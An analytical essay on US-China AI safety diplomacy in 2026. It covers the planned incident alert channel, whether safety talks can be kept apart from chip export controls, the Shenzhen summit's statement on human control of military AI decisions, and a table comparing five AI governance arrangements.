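The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, leads the American side. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two countries would keep competing but had to work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the planned dialogue would cover sharing testing methods and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

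*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a July opinion piece from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), supports keeping such talks narrow. It argues that the major powers already worry about the same few dangers, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, even as they compete over chips. Civil aviation and nuclear safety began with narrow, practical measures, and broader institutions grew from them. The piece recommends testing models before release and reporting serious incidents within about 72 hours. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, so a channel with such a deadline would be better than one without.

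Amodei also wants to keep AI safety separate from chip export controls. In his September essay, he proposed that the United States coordinate with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He repeated the proposal in November and praised the White House for the incident line. He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and chips are what China most lacks. On that view, if the United States traded chips for safety promises, it would give up its main advantage for something it could hardly verify.

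Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo argued in *MIT Technology Review* in January 2025 that nobody could win an AI arms race between the United States and China, and that American restrictions had pushed China towards self-reliance while making cooperation harder. If they are right, the United States cannot keep its controls on chips and expect China to treat safety as a separate matter, because China's leaders see the controls as an attempt to hold their country back.

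Somebody who accepts that argument might propose a trade: China limits its AI development and verifies the limit jointly with the United States in return for more chips. The two issues are closely related, which usually favours linking them. But a country that has bought chips keeps them if it later breaks the limit, so the trade would make a breach more dangerous. Renting out the chips would be safer, because the owner can cut off a customer who cheats. The chips may also be worth less to China than they seem. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence is the H200, and Bessent says they have ordered few of them while China builds its own. The United States would probably have to offer better chips to get much in return, and those would be the most dangerous to hand over.

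Events in November partly tested Graylin and Triolo's warning. On the 16th, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The Treasury, which led the AI dialogue, had written the rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later and promised more cooperation on AI.

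Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xi had made a narrower agreement with President Joe Biden in 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent insisted that the rivalry would not affect the new agreement, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. The agreement therefore stayed separate from the rivalry despite the new chip rule, at least for a few days. But neither military has much reason to let software start a war, so the leaders may have found the agreement easy to make.

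By early December, the talks had produced plans for an incident channel and a dialogue, and a statement about human control of military decisions, but no public limit on how either country develops AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough in Shenzhen. Linkage wasn't the only obstacle. Trump said there that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address its security risks together, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump therefore had little reason to offer chips or anything else in exchange for a limit.

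The incident channel is also less separate from other disputes than it looks. In August 2022, Beijing suspended a military hotline with the United States because the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, had visited Taiwan. The two governments agreed to restore it in November 2023, though they used it little afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The hotline had nothing to do with her visit, and the two militaries most needed it during a crisis over Taiwan. China could likewise suspend the AI channel during a dispute over chips. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, so such a dispute may come soon.

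The governments could better protect the channel by having technical staff run it instead of trade negotiators, and by agreeing in writing that alerts will continue when other talks stop. Neither side could enforce this agreement, but a government that cut off the alerts would then be openly breaking a promise about safety rather than showing its anger about something else.

### How the five compare

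| Arrangement | How easily the parties agreed | How much it binds | How exposed it is to other quarrels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, with separate chapters | Most leading Western developers signed it all, xAI signed one chapter and Meta none | The law binds everyone, with fines since August 2026 | Moderately, mainly through trade disputes with the United States |
| White House Accord, as one package | All six companies signed | No penalties, but some dates that people can check | Heavily, because it rests on goodwill between the companies and the president |
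| Draft bill, with preemption | No agreement yet | Fully, if Congress passes it | Heavily, because a fight over state powers could sink the safety rules |
| Pentagon's demand, tied to its business | No agreement, so the department imposed a penalty | Its contractors have to comply unless the courts intervene | It grew out of such a quarrel |
| US and China channel, apart from chips | Quickly in principle, with the details left open | No known penalties or procedure | Heavily, because of chips, trade and Taiwan |

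The agreements that were easiest to reach are the least binding. All six companies signed an Accord without penalties, and two rival governments endorsed a channel whose rules nobody has published. The EU code is the exception, since most companies signed it and it has real force. They had less to lose by signing because the law already bound them, and a signature made compliance easier to prove. Since the law applied regardless, the Commission also gave up little by letting them choose which chapters to sign. By contrast, if American companies could choose among the Accord's four layers, they could avoid having an auditor altogether.

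The EU faces outside pressure over its rules. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies, and a future trade deal could weaken the Act or its enforcement. But changing a law takes a vote, and companies have to obey it until then, whereas China can stop answering a hotline immediately.

An agreement can survive a dispute that threatens it. Amodei signed the Accord at the White House four days after the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon, while his company was considering its next appeal. Neither he nor Trump delayed the Accord until the lawsuit ended. That was sensible but also easy, because the Accord required so little of either man. If it had included a binding cap on research, each would have had something worth withholding.
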